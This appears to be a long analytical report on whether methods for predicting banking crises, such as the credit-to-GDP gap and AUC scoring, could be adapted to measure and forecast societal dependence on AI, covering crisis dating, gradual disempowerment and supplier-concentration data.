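*Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) found that machine learning predicted crises better than the logit. They used annual data for 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. After they removed the world wars, the later 1930s, the aftermath of each crisis and years with missing data, 49 crises remained. Their best model, extremely randomised trees (a variant of the random forest), had an AUC of 0.870, against 0.822 for the logit. When they set the thresholds so that each model caught 80 per cent of pre-crisis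 years, the trees gave false alarms in 18 per cent of calm years and the logit in 31 per cent.

These scores come from cross-validation, which is less strict than a forward test. Bluwstein and colleagues divided the observations at random into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test set. No model is tested on observations it was fitted to, but a model tested on a crisis in 1890 may have been fitted to data from 2008. They preferred cross-validation because a forward test contains too few crises to compare the models reliably. They also ran a forward test, starting in 1946, and found no statistically significant differences between the models.

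| AUC | Beutel: fit to history | Beutel: forward, 2005–2016 | Bluwstein: cross-validation | Bluwstein: forward, 1946–2016 | Bluwstein: forward, 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Single decision tree | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

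The logit scored 0.85 and 0.87 in the two studies' forward tests, which covered nearly the same years. The studies' results for the other methods differ, and the data probably explain much of the difference. Beutel and colleagues had only 13 crises before the global financial crisis on which to train their models, while Bluwstein and colleagues had crises going back to the 19th century. Bluwstein and colleagues also included the average credit growth and interest rates of other countries, whereas Beutel and colleagues used almost entirely national indicators.

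Beutel and colleagues suspect that a shortage of crises also explains why a 2017 forward test by Holopainen and Sarlin favoured machine learning. More than 95 per cent of the pre-crisis quarters in their data fell within the test period, so their first models were fitted to very few crises and the results depended heavily on which ones those were.

A more complex model may predict better when trained on a century of crises, but neither study reliably shows this for forward prediction.

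### Trends that change afterwards

The credit gap is also unreliable in real time because its estimated trend changes as later data become available. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, so a reading of 5 points could eventually become zero or 10. The revisions came mainly from the filter used to estimate the trend, rather than from corrections to the underlying statistics. The filter is least reliable for the most recent period, which is the one officials have to judge, because there are no later data to help place the trend.

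Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that an official needs a gap that predicts crises, whether or not it matches the gap that economists will calculate ten years later. They compared the usual gap with one whose trend also used future data. The gap with future data was better only in the last year before a crisis. The usual gap was much better at the longer horizons that matter for building up capital.

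Giese, Andersen and colleagues, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy*, explain how this can happen. During a boom, a trend that uses only past data lags behind the rising ratio, so the gap opens early. In British data, the gap based on this trend signalled the booms of the late 1980s and mid-2000s somewhat sooner than the gap that also used future data. Giese and colleagues also found that revisions to British statistics changed the credit-to-GDP ratio considerably but changed the gap less, because the trend moved in the same direction as the ratio.

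This is a good defence of the credit gap, but it depends on having a record of crises. If an index of AI dependence changed as much when new data arrived, its designers could not defend it this way, because they would have no such record.

### Disputes over the filter

Hamilton (2018) argued that economists should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, partly because it can create cycles that are not in the underlying data. He proposed predicting each quarter's ratio from its values about five years earlier and treating the prediction error as the gap. If people have borrowed much more than predicted, the gap is large.

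Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, accept Hamilton's criticisms of the filter but argue that the choice between the two methods should depend on how well each predicts crises. They compared the methods on 41 economies with 27 crises. When they fitted Hamilton's formula to each country separately, it worked much better with hindsight than in real time. During a long boom, such as the American one in the early 2000s, the formula is refitted each quarter and starts to predict fast borrowing, so the prediction error stays small. One version from an earlier study by other economists had no statistically significant power to predict crises in real time.

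Fitting a single formula to all the countries together largely solved this problem. The new gap then had an AUC of 0.80 and the standard gap 0.77, a difference that was not statistically significant. With thresholds chosen by the same rule, both gaps flagged 66 per cent of pre-crisis quarters. The new gap gave false alarms in 27 per cent of calm quarters and the standard gap in 29 per cent. Over ten years, an official who used the new gap instead of the standard one could expect to make one fewer wrong quarterly call. With either gap, she would be wrong for about three of those ten years, counting both false alarms and missed warnings. Drehmann and Yetman conclude that this uncertainty matters far more than the choice of filter.

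Kauko and Tölö (2020), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, questioned the smoothing factor of 400,000. BIS economists had chosen it using data from 1980 to 2009, a short period for estimating such a smooth trend. A trend for 1990 would use only a decade of data and be almost a straight line. Kauko and Tölö tried a wide range of values on nearly 150 years of annual data. The best was equivalent to about 26,000 in quarterly data, but it raised the AUC only from 0.612 to 0.633, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

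Both scores are low, which is more worrying than the difference between them. The standard gap had an AUC of 0.77 for crises after 1980, but only 0.61 for crises before the Second World War. The older crises were not used to choose the smoothing parameter of 400,000, so they provide an out-of-sample test on earlier data. The test isn't entirely fair, since the old data cover only bank loans and a given gap may have meant something different under the financial rules of 1900. Still, the gap clearly works best in the period its designers studied. The score also depends on which events count as crises. With another well-known list of crisis dates, the standard gap scored only 0.54 over the whole 150 years.

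### Crises that come from abroad

Germany's credit ratio was well below trend before its banks got into trouble in 2007. Drehmann defended the credit gap as an indicator by arguing that the losses came from abroad. Later studies by Beutel and colleagues and by Drehmann and Yetman exclude crises with purely foreign causes. Beutel and colleagues do so because a model built on national indicators could not be expected to foresee them. Excluding these crises is sensible when the aim is to compare methods, but the resulting scores apply only to crises with at least some domestic causes, and a German official in 2006 could not have known whether the coming crisis would be one of them.

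How crises are classified can change an indicator's whole record for a country. Drehmann counted Germany's high gap around 2000 as a false alarm and the trouble of 2007 as a missed crisis. Beutel and colleagues use a list that has a German crisis from 2001 to 2003 and none in 2007. By that list, the high gap would probably count as a correct warning, and there would be no crisis to miss in 2007.

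Bluwstein and colleagues added indicators for the rest of the world. Two of these contributed more to the models' predictions than any national indicator: average credit growth in other countries and the average slope of those countries' yield curves (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). Drehmann had classed Sweden's 2008 crisis as imported, but the tree models predicted it mainly from global credit growth. This suggests that some imported crises are predictable, though not from the affected country's own data.

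World averages still don't show when a few important banks have all lent to the same place. The trees completely missed 6 of the 49 crises, including the British crisis of 1890 and the American one of 1984. British losses in 1890 came largely from Argentina, and American banks in 1984 were heavily exposed to Latin America.

Other failures have little to do with a lending boom in any country. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after higher interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The credit gap doesn't measure banks' exposure to interest rates or to sudden withdrawals, so any warning it gave would have been a coincidence.

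### Warnings that people act on

When a country heeds a warning and prevents a crisis, the warning looks wrong. Suppose 15 countries are heading for a crisis. An indicator flags 10 of them, along with 10 countries that are in no danger. If nobody acts, all 15 crises happen, the prediction rate is 67 per cent, and half of the 20 warnings are correct.

Now suppose that officials respond to every warning and prevent half of the crises they were warned about. Ten crises still happen, five with a warning and five without. The prediction rate falls to 50 per cent, and only a quarter of the warnings come true. If officials prevented every crisis they were warned about, all 20 warnings would be recorded as false alarms and the five remaining crises as missed. The indicator would look worthless although it had been very useful.

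Drehmann and Tsatsaronis expect the link between the credit gap and crises to weaken now that supervisors use the gap. They cite the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a variable can become less informative once officials use it to guide policy. They would see a weaker link as a sign of success and no reason to abandon the gap. Bluwstein and colleagues similarly suggest that some of their false alarms may have been correct warnings of crises that policy averted.

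They may be right, but the same argument could be used to defend a useless indicator. Telling averted crises from false alarms requires evidence about what would have happened without the precaution, which the indicator's own record doesn't contain. The credit gap at least has a long record from before Basel III. If governments acted on an AI-dependence indicator from its first year, it would have no record from before they began acting on it.

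### How many independent crises there are

Eight of the nine crises in the forward test by Beutel and colleagues began between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. Kauko and Tölö found that 12 of the 24 post-war crises in their longer record began in 2007 or 2008. They argue that these were national forms of one crisis and that economists should not treat them as independent observations.

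The crisis dates used by Beutel and colleagues can be used to test a rule that ignores all economic data, warns every country from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2007, and then never warns again. It would flag 52 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters, or 87 per cent, and give false alarms in about 30 per cent of calm quarters. The logit flagged 75 per cent, with false alarms in 15 per cent. If missed crises and false alarms matter equally, the logit is only slightly better than the rule. Nobody could have used the rule at the time, because it depends on knowing when the crisis came, but it shows that a model could score well in this test mostly by warning in the right years. The logit's lower false-alarm rate suggests that it could also tell, to some extent, which countries were in danger.

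Rose and Spiegel (2012) tested that ability more directly by studying a single crisis across 107 countries, so predicting the date correctly could not improve the results. They tried to explain which countries suffered most in 2008 using data from 2006 and earlier, but could not link most of the commonly cited causes to the damage. They measured damage by changes in output, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings, so a country could suffer badly without having a banking crisis of its own. Their result is therefore compatible with the logit's moderate success, but it casts doubt on whether the indicators can rank countries by how much they would suffer.

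The models also perform worse in other periods than around 2008. When Beutel and colleagues fitted the logit only to data from late 2005 onwards and used it to predict the earlier crises, its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.68. They note that this is a very hard task, because it meant predicting more than 83 per cent of the data from the rest. But Bluwstein and colleagues found a similar weakness in their forward test, where the logit's AUC was 0.87 for 2004 to 2016 and only 0.70 for 1946 to 2003.

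Kauko and Tölö recommend calibrating indicators, where possible, on countries that have had crises but did not have one in 2008. Only six countries on the list used by Beutel and colleagues had crises but none that began between 2007 and 2009. Those six had eight crises in total, four of which began between 1988 and 1991.

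## What event would an AI-dependence indicator have to predict?

Every score in the banking studies, from the prediction rate to the AUC, depends on a list of crises with start dates. An indicator of AI dependence would need a similar list, or at least a rule for deciding what belongs on it, and such a rule is hard to write even for banks.

### How economists date a banking crisis

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, list 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. They usually require both significant distress, such as bank runs, losses or closures, and significant government intervention in response. Intervention is significant if the authorities took at least three of these six measures:

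- freezing deposits or temporarily closing banks
- nationalising important banks
- spending at least 3 per cent of GDP on restructuring banks
- lending banks emergency funds worth at least 5 per cent of their deposits and foreign liabilities
- giving significant guarantees of banks' debts
- buying assets from banks worth at least 5 per cent of GDP

The crisis begins in the first year that meets both conditions. Severe losses alone are enough, for example if bank closures affect at least 20 per cent of the banking system's assets. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that they chose these cut-offs by judgement.

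Laeven and Valencia look at government intervention because losses are often hard to measure, and because a rescue can delay or hide them. Their list of systemic crises therefore depends partly on what governments did. Credit Suisse, which held 14.2 per cent of Swiss banking assets, failed in March 2023. The central bank's emergency lending came to 4.5 per cent of the banking system's liabilities, just under the 5 per cent cut-off for one of the six intervention measures. Slightly more lending would have met that measure, but the episode would still have fallen short of the required three. Laeven and Valencia do not count it as a systemic crisis, and they credit the authorities' speed with avoiding wider damage. A researcher who uses their list must therefore score a Swiss warning in 2022 as a false alarm.

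This definition doesn't mention how much people borrowed beforehand, which is a strength because it means the credit gap's predictions can turn out to be wrong. Several of the newest crises on the list, including those in Angola and Azerbaijan, followed a fall in oil prices.

### How disputed dates change the results

*Identifying and dating systemic banking crises* (Chaudron and de Haan, 2014) compares lists of crises in 99 countries from 1976 to 2004. Of the country-years marked as a systemic crisis in either Laeven and Valencia's list or an older one by Caprio and colleagues, only 44 per cent were marked in both. This is partly because Laeven and Valencia cap crises at five years, but start dates differ too. For example, Norway's crisis starts in 1987 on one well-known list and in the second half of 1991 on another (Romer and Romer, 2015, *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises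 in Advanced Countries*).

Suppose an indicator with a three-year horizon was high in Norway in 1985 and normal from 1988 onwards. It predicted the crisis if we use the earlier date for the crisis, but if we use the later date, it gave a false alarm and then missed the crisis.

*Outliers do Matter* (Širaňová and Zeleňák, 2021) tested whether such differences affect the choice of indicators. It checked indicators that the European Commission already uses to monitor economies against several lists of crises. The lists agreed fairly well if the dates could differ by a year, and most of the weak indicators were weak whichever list was used. But which of the other indicators were statistically significant often depended on a few crises that the lists classified differently.

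Hindsight can also bias how researchers identify and date crises. Romer and Romer suspect that researchers look harder for a crisis when they know that a severe recession followed, or date its start earlier than anyone could have at the time. This would make crises look more damaging than they are. For AI dependence, an authority could still avoid this bias by publishing its definition of the event before the first one occurs.

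### Three candidate events

A definition of an AI event needs a unit for counting events, an onset, a severity cut-off and a way to observe the event. No standard definitions exist, so the ones below are illustrations. Their cut-offs are as much a matter of judgement as those for banking crises. "Essential functions" here means services such as payments, hospitals and emergency calls.

| | Sudden loss of AI services | Same error by many users | Loss of the power to withdraw AI |
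|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | One country in one quarter | One model in one country | One country in one year |
| **Onset** | The hour when an essential function first falls below its minimum level for lack of AI | The date of the first wrong decision | The first year when essential functions could not return to their minimum level within 90 days of losing AI |
| **Severity cut-off** | Two functions at less than half their normal output for 24 hours | Ten organisations and 100,000 people affected | Half of all essential functions |
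| **How to observe it** | Operators' logs and incident reports | Independent checks on a sample of past decisions | Regular drills without AI |

For a sudden loss of AI, the event has to be the failure of the essential function, since an outage may do little harm where staff can take over. If indicators were tested against a list of outages, they could score well by predicting technical faults at suppliers, which are triggers, rather than dependence. If a government keeps hospitals open by sending in hundreds of temporary staff, there might be no failure in the logs, so the list of events should perhaps also include large emergency interventions, as Laeven and Valencia's list of banking crises does.

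The second event can happen while every AI service is running normally. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models. For example, a hundred lenders might use one model that wrongly rejects the same kind of applicant. The error might begin in March and come to light two years later. Dating the event to March fits what the indicator should predict, but then nobody can complete the list of events until long afterwards. Banking has a milder version of this problem. *Do Changes in Risk Perception Predict Systemic Banking Crises?* dates the start of Japan's crisis to 1992, when financial institutions began to fail, while Laeven and Valencia's list dates it to 1997.

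The record of shared errors could also be biased. People find errors only if they can still check the model's work, so a country that had lost this ability might record fewer events as it became more dependent. The indicator's high readings for that country would then look like false alarms. An authority could reduce the bias by having independent experts re-examine the same proportion of decisions in every country.

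### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The third event is a narrow version of a much larger concern. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
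2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that lives on income tax, for example, has reason to educate its citizens.
3. If AI takes over more of that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
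5. The systems affect one another, so problems spread. For instance, a company can use its economic power to obtain weaker regulation.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

Firms and governments would go along with this because those that kept people in charge would lose out to rivals that did not.

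The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which Kulveit and colleagues support with the example of rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue and can give their citizens less attention. This is reasonable evidence that a government's need for its people matters, but it doesn't show how far that need must fall before people lose their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may be richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities. An indicator designed to predict falling incomes would miss the relative kind.

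*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička objects that both include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people have often pushed back in the past. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. People often try to restore a freedom they feel is threatened, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions. He expects some countries to change course, reverse or go through sudden upheavals, partly because people will act on what they expect AI to do before it does it.

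This is a stronger argument against a smooth decline than against disempowerment itself. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who resist and automated security forces to make protest less effective. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly, though he doesn't show that resistance would usually succeed. He also accepts that the gradual process they describe could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

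The disagreement affects whether anyone could test an indicator. If disempowerment is global and permanent, it can happen only once, and no unaffected countries would remain for comparison. If Jedlička is right, countries will follow different paths and some will recover, so researchers could compare them.

### Does a slow erosion have an onset?

Suppose that 20 per cent of a country's essential services cannot run without AI, and that this share rises by 4 percentage points a year. If a crisis is defined as the share reaching 40 per cent, it begins in year 5, but if the cut-off is 60 per cent, it begins in year 10. A warning in year 3 that a crisis will begin within three years is therefore correct under the first definition and a false alarm under the second.

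Banking cut-offs are arbitrary too, but they matter less because most crises go well past them. On Laeven and Valencia's list, emergency lending peaks at a median of 20 per cent of deposits and foreign liabilities, four times the cut-off, so raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 per cent would probably remove few crises. A steady erosion crosses any cut-off gradually, so every change in the cut-off changes the date assigned to the event.

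The prediction could also be circular if the event is defined by the indicator itself. If the event is the share of services without a fallback passing 60 per cent, a share of 55 per cent will predict it very well. The AUC might be close to 1, but officials would learn only that a rising share was likely to keep rising. The credit gap avoids this problem because a country can have a great deal of debt without its banks failing.

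Kulveit and colleagues note that researchers lack external reference points for measuring how well many of these systems serve people, and they leave it to future research to locate any tipping points.

Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, delegating decisions to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people have a realistic way to regain their influence. Losing the last such way could, in principle, be the event to predict. But people might discover the loss only by trying to take back control and failing, perhaps years after it happened.

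Drills can partly solve this for particular services, at least during the drill. But no drill can show whether a whole society could regain influence over its economy or government. A country might pass every drill while its citizens gradually lost their say in how AI was used.

### Predicting an amount instead of an event

Researchers can avoid choosing an onset by predicting how bad things will get. Romer and Romer measured severity by replacing the usual yes-or-no list of crises with a scale of financial distress from 0 to 15. They graded 24 countries twice a year from 1967 to 2007, using reports published at the time by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A yes-or-no list can treat Japan's distress, which lasted more than a decade and was extreme at times, as equal to Sweden's short, moderate crisis.

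A scale's accuracy depends on its sources. In *Identifying Banking Crises*, Baron criticizes the OECD reports for overlooking some major crises, including Spain's in 1977. Baron, Verner and Xiong used falls in bank share prices to find several crises that historians had forgotten. This is a good reason for an authority to keep detailed records of AI failures as well as a list of the worst ones, so that later researchers can correct the list.

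Growth-at-risk models predict the low end of the range of possible GDP growth, for example the rate that growth has only a 5 per cent chance of falling below. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) studied how this range varies with financial conditions, such as how cheaply and easily firms can borrow.

The method is quantile regression. Let $x_t$ be financial conditions in quarter $t$ and $g_{t+h}$ GDP growth $h$ quarters later. Ordinary regression draws a line through the average outcome. For the worst 5 per cent, quantile regression chooses the line $a+bx_t$ that minimises

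$$\sum_t w_t\,\big|g_{t+h}-(a+bx_t)\big|,\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}0.95 & \text{if growth is below the line}\\ 0.05 & \text{if growth is above it}\end{cases}$$

A point below the line counts 19 times as much as one the same distance above it. This pushes the line down until only about 5 per cent of the points are below it. Equal weights would give a line for the median.

Liberty Street Economics (2018), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that as financial conditions tighten, the worst 5 per cent of growth outcomes fall most steeply, while the best hardly change. A forecast of average growth would therefore miss much of the added risk.

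Scoring a forecast of the 5th percentile of growth doesn't require a list of crises. Over 200 quarters, growth should fall below the forecast about ten times. A constant forecast equal to the historical 5th percentile might pass this test too, so a useful model must also have smaller weighted errors than the constant forecast.

Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl found in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability* that credit spreads move with the risk of very weak growth but give limited advance warning of it. Borrowing outside the financial sector gives an earlier signal.

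For AI, the outcome could be the share of normal output that essential services maintain during a drill or a real outage. A model might use the number of suppliers and trained staff available today to predict the worst 5 per cent of results two years ahead. A fall in output from 90 to 70 per cent of normal would count as bad and a fall to 30 per cent as much worse, with no cut-off between them.

This removes the need for an onset, but the data must still include bad outcomes. Three years of quarterly data from one country would provide 12 observations, and on average fewer than one would be in the worst 5 per cent. Thirty countries would provide 360 observations, with about 18 in the worst 5 per cent, but many of those 18 might come from a single failure at a shared supplier.

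Human influence as a whole is harder to predict even in this way, because there is no agreed measure of it. GDP is unsuitable because relative disempowerment could happen during an economic boom. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These show how much people delegate, but not whether they could reverse the delegation.

### Where the banking method fits

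The banking method fits a sudden loss of AI services best. Such an event has a clear start, can happen more than once and may affect some countries but not others. If enough occurred, researchers could calculate prediction and false-alarm rates. Shared errors fit less well, because researchers would often have to revise their dates and the count would depend on how carefully people checked.

Predicting the results of repeated drills makes more sense than predicting a single date when the concern is whether people can still withdraw AI. Neither approach works for a general loss of human influence. Anyone warning of that would have to rely on evidence for each premise of the argument, and such evidence cannot give a false-alarm rate.

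An indicator that predicts sudden losses might still miss slower ones, and these could get worse even as more reliable suppliers make sudden losses rarer.

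## What can be measured about AI use and the concentration of its suppliers?

Governments, polling companies and AI developers publish a lot about who uses AI, much less about how many users share a supplier, and almost nothing about how users would cope without AI.

### Surveys of businesses and workers

The US Census Bureau publishes results from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, more often than almost any other source. The Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and whether they planned to within six months, according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. By late 2026 about a quarter of US businesses used AI, as did more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing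 firms, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026).

In surveys of firms, a firm counts as a user whether one employee or all of them use AI. The polling company Gallup surveys workers instead. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily (Gallup, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

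Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how surveys measure it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20 per cent of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025. In an ECB survey of more than 5,000 euro area firms late that year, 70 per cent said they used AI, though only 7 per cent used it intensively, as Il Sole 24 Ore reports. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), an analysis for the ECB, warns that surveys of AI use are not directly comparable because their definitions, populations and questions differ. If a statistical office reworded its question, the reported rate could jump even if no firm had changed how it used AI.

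A trend like the one used to calculate the credit gap needs about ten years of data, even when surveys are frequent, because 260 fortnightly readings cover the same period as 40 quarterly ones.

Adoption figures also stop being informative once nearly everyone uses AI. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that almost nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI. That share can rise by little more than ten percentage points, but the banks could still become much more dependent, for example by moving AI from drafting emails to approving payments. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said that most of their current uses involve limited autonomy. A survey would need questions about autonomy to detect a change.

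### Usage records from AI companies

AI companies can see how people use their products without asking them. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use Claude, its AI assistant. The index separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from uses in which Claude helps the user do it. EconoTimes, citing the ECB analysis, reports that automation rose from 27 per cent of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August.

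This share is a closer measure of dependence than a count of users, because people who hand over whole tasks may in time find it harder to take them back. But the share could also have risen because new customers automated more from the start. The index covers only one company's users, and it cannot show whether they have another way to do the work. Companies also choose what to publish, so an authority that relied on such figures could lose them at any time.

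### What financial authorities collect

In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members on how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, most often by surveying financial firms. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published overall results.

Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. An authority with annual data would get about three readings in the three years before a crisis, while the quarterly credit gap gives twelve. If the last survey took a year to process, the authority would have only two.

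Banks also define third-party models differently. Some report a model they bought and adapted as a third-party model, while others report it as their own, so two banks with identical systems can report very different levels of reliance on outside suppliers. Most of the surveys and reporting schemes were voluntary, and the firms that answered may not be typical.

The FSB divides possible indicators into direct ones, which measure adoption or a vulnerability itself, and proxies, which give only indirect evidence. A direct indicator of adoption would be an inventory of each firm's uses of AI, sorted by activity, type of AI and importance. Proxies for adoption include AI patents, job advertisements for AI specialists, technology spending and mentions of AI in company reports.

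Proxies are easy to collect, but they can suggest the wrong trend. AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks rose for years, then levelled off over roughly the three years to 2025. But in the Census survey, US lenders' use of AI rose sharply in 2025. One likely reason for the difference is that a bank that rents a finished model from an AI company has little to patent. If so, patent numbers could stay flat while banks grow more dependent on suppliers.

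For dependence on third parties, the FSB suggests indicators in five groups. The main ones are:

- *Relationships with suppliers*: the share of AI applications that third parties provide, the share that use pre-trained models, the share that run outside the firm's own premises, and firms' reports of incidents at their AI suppliers.
- *Criticality*: registers of critical AI services, the number of critical applications from third parties, and the AI services that banks name in their recovery plans.
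- *Concentration*: the number of critical services that rely on one supplier or a group of connected suppliers, each supplier's market share, and exposure to AI services from particular countries.
- *Substitutability*: the relative cost and performance of widely used services, the time and cost of switching, the number of competitive suppliers, and the number of firms whose AI supplier controls several layers of the system.
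- *Systemic importance*: the number of systemically important firms that rely on third-party AI for critical operations, and the share of the sector's assets held by all firms that do.

This list covers much of what Shelby looks for in a single firm and extends it to a whole sector. Its main gap is that no indicator measures fallback capacity. Authorities have made the least progress with the indicators closest to dependence. Many authorities ask how many applications come from outside suppliers, but only a few ask which are critical, and the FSB found little evidence that any examine substitutability in depth.

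Surveys that do ask how critical AI is usually rely on the firms' own judgement. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, carried out with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms rated about 16 per cent of their third-party uses of AI as highly material. The ratings may be accurate, but a firm that has never had to work without a service may not know how much it matters.

### Market shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

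The same British surveys are among the best public sources on concentration. In them, firms name their top three suppliers of models, cloud computing and data. The three model suppliers named most often accounted for 44 per cent of mentions in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The top three cloud suppliers accounted for about three quarters of usage.

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If $s_i$ is the market share of supplier $i$ in per cent, then

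$$\text{HHI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures a market's concentration by adding the squares of its suppliers' percentage shares, which gives large suppliers extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Four suppliers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

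Calculating the index requires every supplier's share, and the combined share of the top three is a poor substitute. The three largest model suppliers have 44 per cent between them. If many tiny firms divide the rest, the score could be about 650 if the three have equal shares, or about 1,900 if one of them has nearly all of the 44 per cent. The British figure is compatible with both an unconcentrated market and a highly concentrated one. For cloud computing, the same reasoning gives a score of at least about 1,875, so that market is highly concentrated however its three largest suppliers divide their share.

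Concentration can also look low among the suppliers that firms deal with directly but be high further down the supply chain. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of a country's AI models, so the HHI for models is 2,000. If three of them rent computing from the same cloud company and the other two each use a different one, the cloud companies' shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and the HHI for cloud computing is 4,400. A failure at the largest cloud company would stop the models of three of the five suppliers at once.

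Banks that build their own models can have the same problem. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) held workshops with 13 banks on their use of AI. Most had built their own systems for assessing credit and detecting fraud, but the systems tended to run on a cloud provider's computers. A count of model suppliers would leave out the cloud providers, so these banks would appear largely independent.

The FSB recommends tracking every layer of the AI supply chain: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. This is difficult because a bank may have no contract with the chip maker or data centre it relies on. Some of the largest technology companies now operate in several layers and may set prices that discourage customers from mixing their products with a rival's.

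The HHI also treats all customers alike. A supplier with 10 per cent of the market might provide half of the services that hospitals cannot do without. To calculate the index for critical services alone, an authority would need the registers of critical services that the FSB recommends.

### The lag of downloadable models

Even a monopoly is less worrying if its customers can replace it quickly. One rough sign of how easily they could is the lag between the best closed models, which run only with the developer's permission, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the lag is three months, a firm that loses its closed model could in principle switch to an open-weight model and get about the quality it had three months earlier. The open-weight model's developer could not withdraw it, because the firm would have its own copy.

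*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compared models by their benchmark scores and estimated the lag at about three months in December 2026. The best downloadable model was Chinese, and the best American one was about six months behind, so the lag was twice as long for a government agency that cannot use Chinese models. The lag also depends on the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

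The lag is a poor guide to how long switching takes. A firm needs its own computers or a cloud company to run the new model, and engineers to adapt its software and test the results. A hospital might need months to approve a replacement, even one that matched the original on every benchmark. A short average lag can also mislead about the newest uses of AI, because a task that only became possible last month may have no open-weight substitute.

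The FSB suggests estimating the time and cost of switching, which is much closer to what an authority needs to know. But those estimates would have to come from the firms, and a firm that has never switched can only guess.

### Shared models and similar decisions

Firms that use the same or similar models may all make the same mistake or react in the same way, which can expose them to the same losses. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) lists this risk separately from concentration, where a small number of providers can create single points of failure. If a hundred banks download the same open-weight model and run it on their own computers, they avoid relying on a single provider but are still exposed to the model's shared errors.

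EconoTimes reports that a November 2026 ECB analysis found AI could expose financial firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. A bank might use a model to score loan applicants while an asset manager uses the same model to choose investments. An authority that recorded only the tasks would miss this overlap, so it would also have to record which model each firm uses. Banks are also exposed indirectly, through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing. The analysis included a new indicator of companies' exposure to the opportunities and risks of AI, which was mainly in information technology and finance. The ECB called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

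The FSB says that no direct indicators of AI-driven market correlation are available yet, and few authorities collect anything on the subject. It suggests three kinds of proxy:

- the number of financial firms that use each popular model, its features or its training data
- statistical links between AI adoption and how much prices swing or move together
- how much freedom AI has to trade, lend or allocate money without a person's approval

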